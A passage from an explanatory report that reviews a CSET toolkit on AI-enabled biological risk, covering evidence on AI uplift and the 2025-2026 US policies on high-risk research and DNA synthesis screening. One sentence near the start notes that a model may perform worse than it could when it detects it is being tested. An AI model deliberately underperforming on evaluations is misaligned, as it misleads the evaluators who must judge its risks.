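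None of these results measures the chance of a successful attack, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously. Because laws and treaties limit what they can test, researchers use harmless substitutes and often study one step at a time. The only large laboratory trial described here found no clear increase in completed work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls the evidence on biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". Test results may also understate the risk, because a model may perform worse than it could if it detects that it is being tested.

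These views are largely compatible. The evidence that AI helps substantially is strong for computer work and weak for laboratory work. The views differ mostly on how long physical work will hold people back and whether beginners are the right people to worry about.

### Which of the toolkit's statements are out of date?

As Batalis noted, much of a chatbot's information is available elsewhere. That is still true, but it is no longer a good way to judge what chatbots add. Zhang's control group also had internet access, but did far worse than the group with AI. Models can now select and explain information, and help users work out what went wrong.

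Her separation of chatbots, biological tools and laboratory agents is also dated, because one system can now do parts of all three jobs. She partly anticipated this in the 2023 explainer, where she wrote that a chatbot able to run design tools would change what beginners could do.

Batalis's judgment that AI-run laboratories were a more realistic concern in chemistry than in biology needs qualifying, because Liu's team showed a model directing a robot through a biological task. However, the task was short and a person helped. The team did not test whether an AI agent could keep living cells healthy through a long project, which was part of her reason for doubt.

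There are still no agreed standards for judging biological risk. Developers now share some benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was no consensus on how much help to a novice should count as meaningful.

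## How was the toolkit received, and what has become of the policies it relied on?

The toolkit drew little documented response. No one appears to have published an independent review of it, and no government body appears to have adopted it. Three outside experts reviewed it before publication, but their comments on a draft don't amount to an independent assessment. Batalis thanks them by name: Walsh, who built the six-step model of an attack; Alexander Titus, a member of NSCEB; and James Diggans, who led biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience.

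CSET itself made the clearest use of the toolkit when it replied to the AI Safety Institute. It described the toolkit as its newest report and as relevant to many of the institute's questions.

Batalis and Venkatram returned to the theme a year later, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on December 10, 2025. CSET's *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), a short notice of the article, says it discusses how biotechnology and AI are reshaping biosecurity and why safeguards need to be stronger and more adaptable. *From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines*, a biodefense newsletter by Shaw, listed the article as further reading but did not discuss it. Batalis's other op-eds cover DNA screening, cuts to federal research funding and the American response to measles, all of which would matter even without AI.

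Since 2024, the government has adopted several policies of the kind Batalis favored. That doesn't show that she influenced them, because officials could have taken the same ideas directly from the experts whose recommendations she gathered.

### From oversight to a ban

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending AI developers' duty to report on training and safety tests. On May 5, he signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to revise or replace two of the five federal mechanisms she described, the DURC/PEPP Policy and the DNA screening framework. The DURC/PEPP Policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

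The order allowed 120 days for a new research policy, but officials took more than 14 months. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20 and was released on July 28. The DURC/PEPP Policy called for case-by-case review, whereas the new policy bans federal funding outright for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. It also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern abroad.

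A scientist applying for a federal grant must now state in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or might turn into it. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution first assess the risks and benefits. If the funder is still interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that no banned work takes place. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work raised no concern. Scientists who produce a banned result by accident must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

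Much of this system is new as of December 2026. The review body was due to be set up by October 18 and guidance to institutions was due by November 17. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. The suspension that Trump ordered in May 2025 continues to cover federally funded research that might fall under the ban until agencies issue their guidance and the review process exists.

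The policy's treatment of AI largely matches Batalis's two phases. Scientists may use computers to design new biological agents unless an entity of concern is involved, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban AI from hazardous projects. Largely exempting computational design spares a great deal of harmless research, but it also means the policy does little about a dangerous design that never becomes a federally funded experiment.

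### How much of the funding gap remains?

The new research policy does more to make privately funded research visible to the government than to regulate it. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report each year to its main federal funder any privately funded work that meets them. Institutions without federal money still need not set up similar oversight, as under the 2024 policy, but declining to do so may now affect whether they can receive federal money later. Officials acknowledge in the policy that stopping all such research would take further legislation, and an interagency group is to consider what to do about private funding.

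NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, proposed replacing the NIH Guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards. The draft would extend oversight to toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause disease), and naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease. NIH says the new policy would cut red tape for low-risk work. Like the Guidelines, it would cover research at institutions that receive NIH money, even when others fund that research. NIH accepted comments until October 19, and the rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version.

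On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new national policy for screening DNA orders, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI reports that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

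To gain certification, suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, makers vouched for their own screening, but NIST will now test the systems. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern, which makes it responsible for deciding what belongs there. Batalis had described that decision as unresolved, and it remains just as difficult.

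The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027. Here is how the rules now apply to the university and the company from the earlier example:

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 | University project | Company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on high-risk research | Replaced in July 2026; parts still being set up | Binding | Voluntary |
| NIH Guidelines | In force; replacement in draft | Binding | Not binding |
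| Federal Select Agent Program | Not changed by the July policy | Binding | Not binding, as it holds no listed agents |
| DNA buying rule | Replaced in November 2026; being phased in | Binding as each stage begins | Not binding |

So two years of new rules have changed a lot for the university and very little for the company.

王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, cites three scientists who welcomed the screening policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT supported the policy, but wanted makers to screen all customers and expected a heavy burden on institutional biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins called screening one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital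 preparedness.

### Could Congress cover everyone?

The November policy still works through buyers with federal money, but a law could bind suppliers directly. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced on January 29, would require the Commerce Department to write rules making synthetic DNA manufacturers screen both orders and customers. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

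Both bills were still pending in mid-November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them. NTI wants a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, and hopes it will pass early in the next Congress. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bills, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Mandatory screening and recordkeeping for DNA synthesis have unusually broad support. On June 4, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for both. Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA companies also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter. DNA makers have a commercial reason to want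 a universal rule, because companies that screen now compete with others that avoid the cost. AI companies may also prefer a rule that regulates another industry. These motives don't make the proposal wrong. The AI executives' signatures suggest that they don't expect safeguards on their own models to be enough.

Support has not yet produced a law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists congressional gridlock and limits on jurisdiction among the obstacles, and warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. American law can't directly govern every foreign supplier, but Hopkins argues that suppliers abroad may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. That would spread the practice without a treaty, though it would have less effect on companies that don't sell to Americans.

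### One agency or many?

Responsibility is still fragmented, as Batalis found. NIST is taking over the technical side of DNA screening, NIH is rewriting biosafety rules, and two other agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. But the July research policy centralizes some decisions. A single body will review potentially dangerous projects for the whole government, and the president's office must approve each agency's implementation plan.

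Gillum (2025), who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years, argues in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* that leadership and coordination should come from the top of the federal government instead of being spread across agencies. Gillum also criticizes oversight that concentrates on federally funded research at the proposal stage, because risks can change once an experiment begins. The July policy partly meets that criticism by requiring scientists to keep reassessing their work and requiring institutions to review safety plans every year.

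Proposals for a single biosafety and biosecurity agency would go further. Laboratories could get their rules and report accidents in one place, and Congress could give the agency power over private research. But the government would have to merge programs that depend on different expertise, such as farming, medicine and defense, and an error by the only agency would affect every laboratory at once. The Senate screening bill already includes a less drastic first step, an assessment of biosecurity authorities across the government (Franz, 2026, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*).

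### Defining a dangerous outcome

The July policy comes closest to the clear definition of concerning outcomes that Batalis called for. It lists seven, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, or harder to treat or detect. The ban covers any project that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly.

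This replaces the older reliance on lists of agents, which Batalis had defended despite their gaps. With a list, a scientist can simply look up an agent. A definition based on outcomes can cover unknown agents, but someone has to predict what an experiment will do. The policy counts an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts may well disagree about that. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favor stricter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

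The seven outcomes are also imprecise about degree. A slight increase in an agent's ability to spread falls into the same category as a huge one, so the two have to be distinguished when judging the social consequences. The definition was written for research grants, whereas an evaluator testing an AI model needs to know who might use its output.

RAND's risk-scoring tool addresses both problems by combining the effect of a biological change with the capability of the actor attempting it. A change with severe effects may therefore pose little immediate risk if only a beginner is attempting it, but much more if a well-equipped laboratory is. This fits the evidence that uplift differs between beginners and experts. Scores can also go out of date, because a better AI model may increase what the same actor can do.

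NTI's scheme sets out how developers should control access to a biological tool once they have judged its risk. Low-risk tools can stay widely available, while riskier ones go only to users who pass stricter checks. This would burden harmless research less than a single rule for all biological AI. The scheme still depends on a sound way of assigning risk levels and on developers keeping control of the riskier tools.

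### A later plan for layered defense

In August 2026, a group at Harvard published *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a much longer plan that also relies on several layers of defense. It is organized by what defenders do: prevent an attack, detect it, trace it, respond to it and recover. This makes it easier to see which capabilities a government needs to build. Batalis organizes her toolkit by what an attacker or scientist does, which makes it easier to see where a safeguard would interrupt a project.

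The Harvard plan also puts less emphasis on prevention. Batalis attaches most of her options to the steps before any infection spreads, while the Harvard group gives prevention only 33 of the 120 pages on its five lines of defense. AI models and biological data take up 27 of those 33 pages, and DNA screening and laboratory regulation share the other six. Accidents, which have their own route in the toolkit, are therefore less prominent in the Harvard plan's treatment of prevention.

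Both plans treat the ability to withstand and trace an attack as a deterrent. For Batalis this is one option at the first stage, while the Harvard group builds its whole framework around it. This kind of deterrence works best against attackers who want a large outbreak and fear being caught. It would be less effective against someone who only wants to cause panic, since even a small attack could cause it.

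### The case for concentrating on AI or data

Layering safeguards takes money and political attention, which are both limited. One alternative is to concentrate on AI models. Only a few companies develop the most capable general models, while Shaw describes a global map of DNA synthesis that draws on data from more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries. A safeguard in a hosted model also applies to every user, including people at private companies that most federal biosafety rules don't cover. AI is also improving quickly, and the signers of the June letter saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode".

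Another option is to control the most sensitive biological data. Its main appeal is that if open models are never trained on the riskiest data, there is less need to control every copy afterward. Restricting a small set of data might also disrupt less research than restricting whole classes of tools.

AI and data controls don't address people who don't need AI, or laboratory accidents. Limits on data can't recall what scientists have already published, and Batalis and Venkatram warned that such limits could make models worse at recognizing dangerous molecules. Checks on materials also apply at the physical stage, where beginners in Hong's trial struggled even with AI. There is therefore a better case for spending more on AI and data controls next than for neglecting the other safeguards. The case for these controls would be stronger if AI began to remove practical obstacles in the laboratory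 as well as in work done on a computer.
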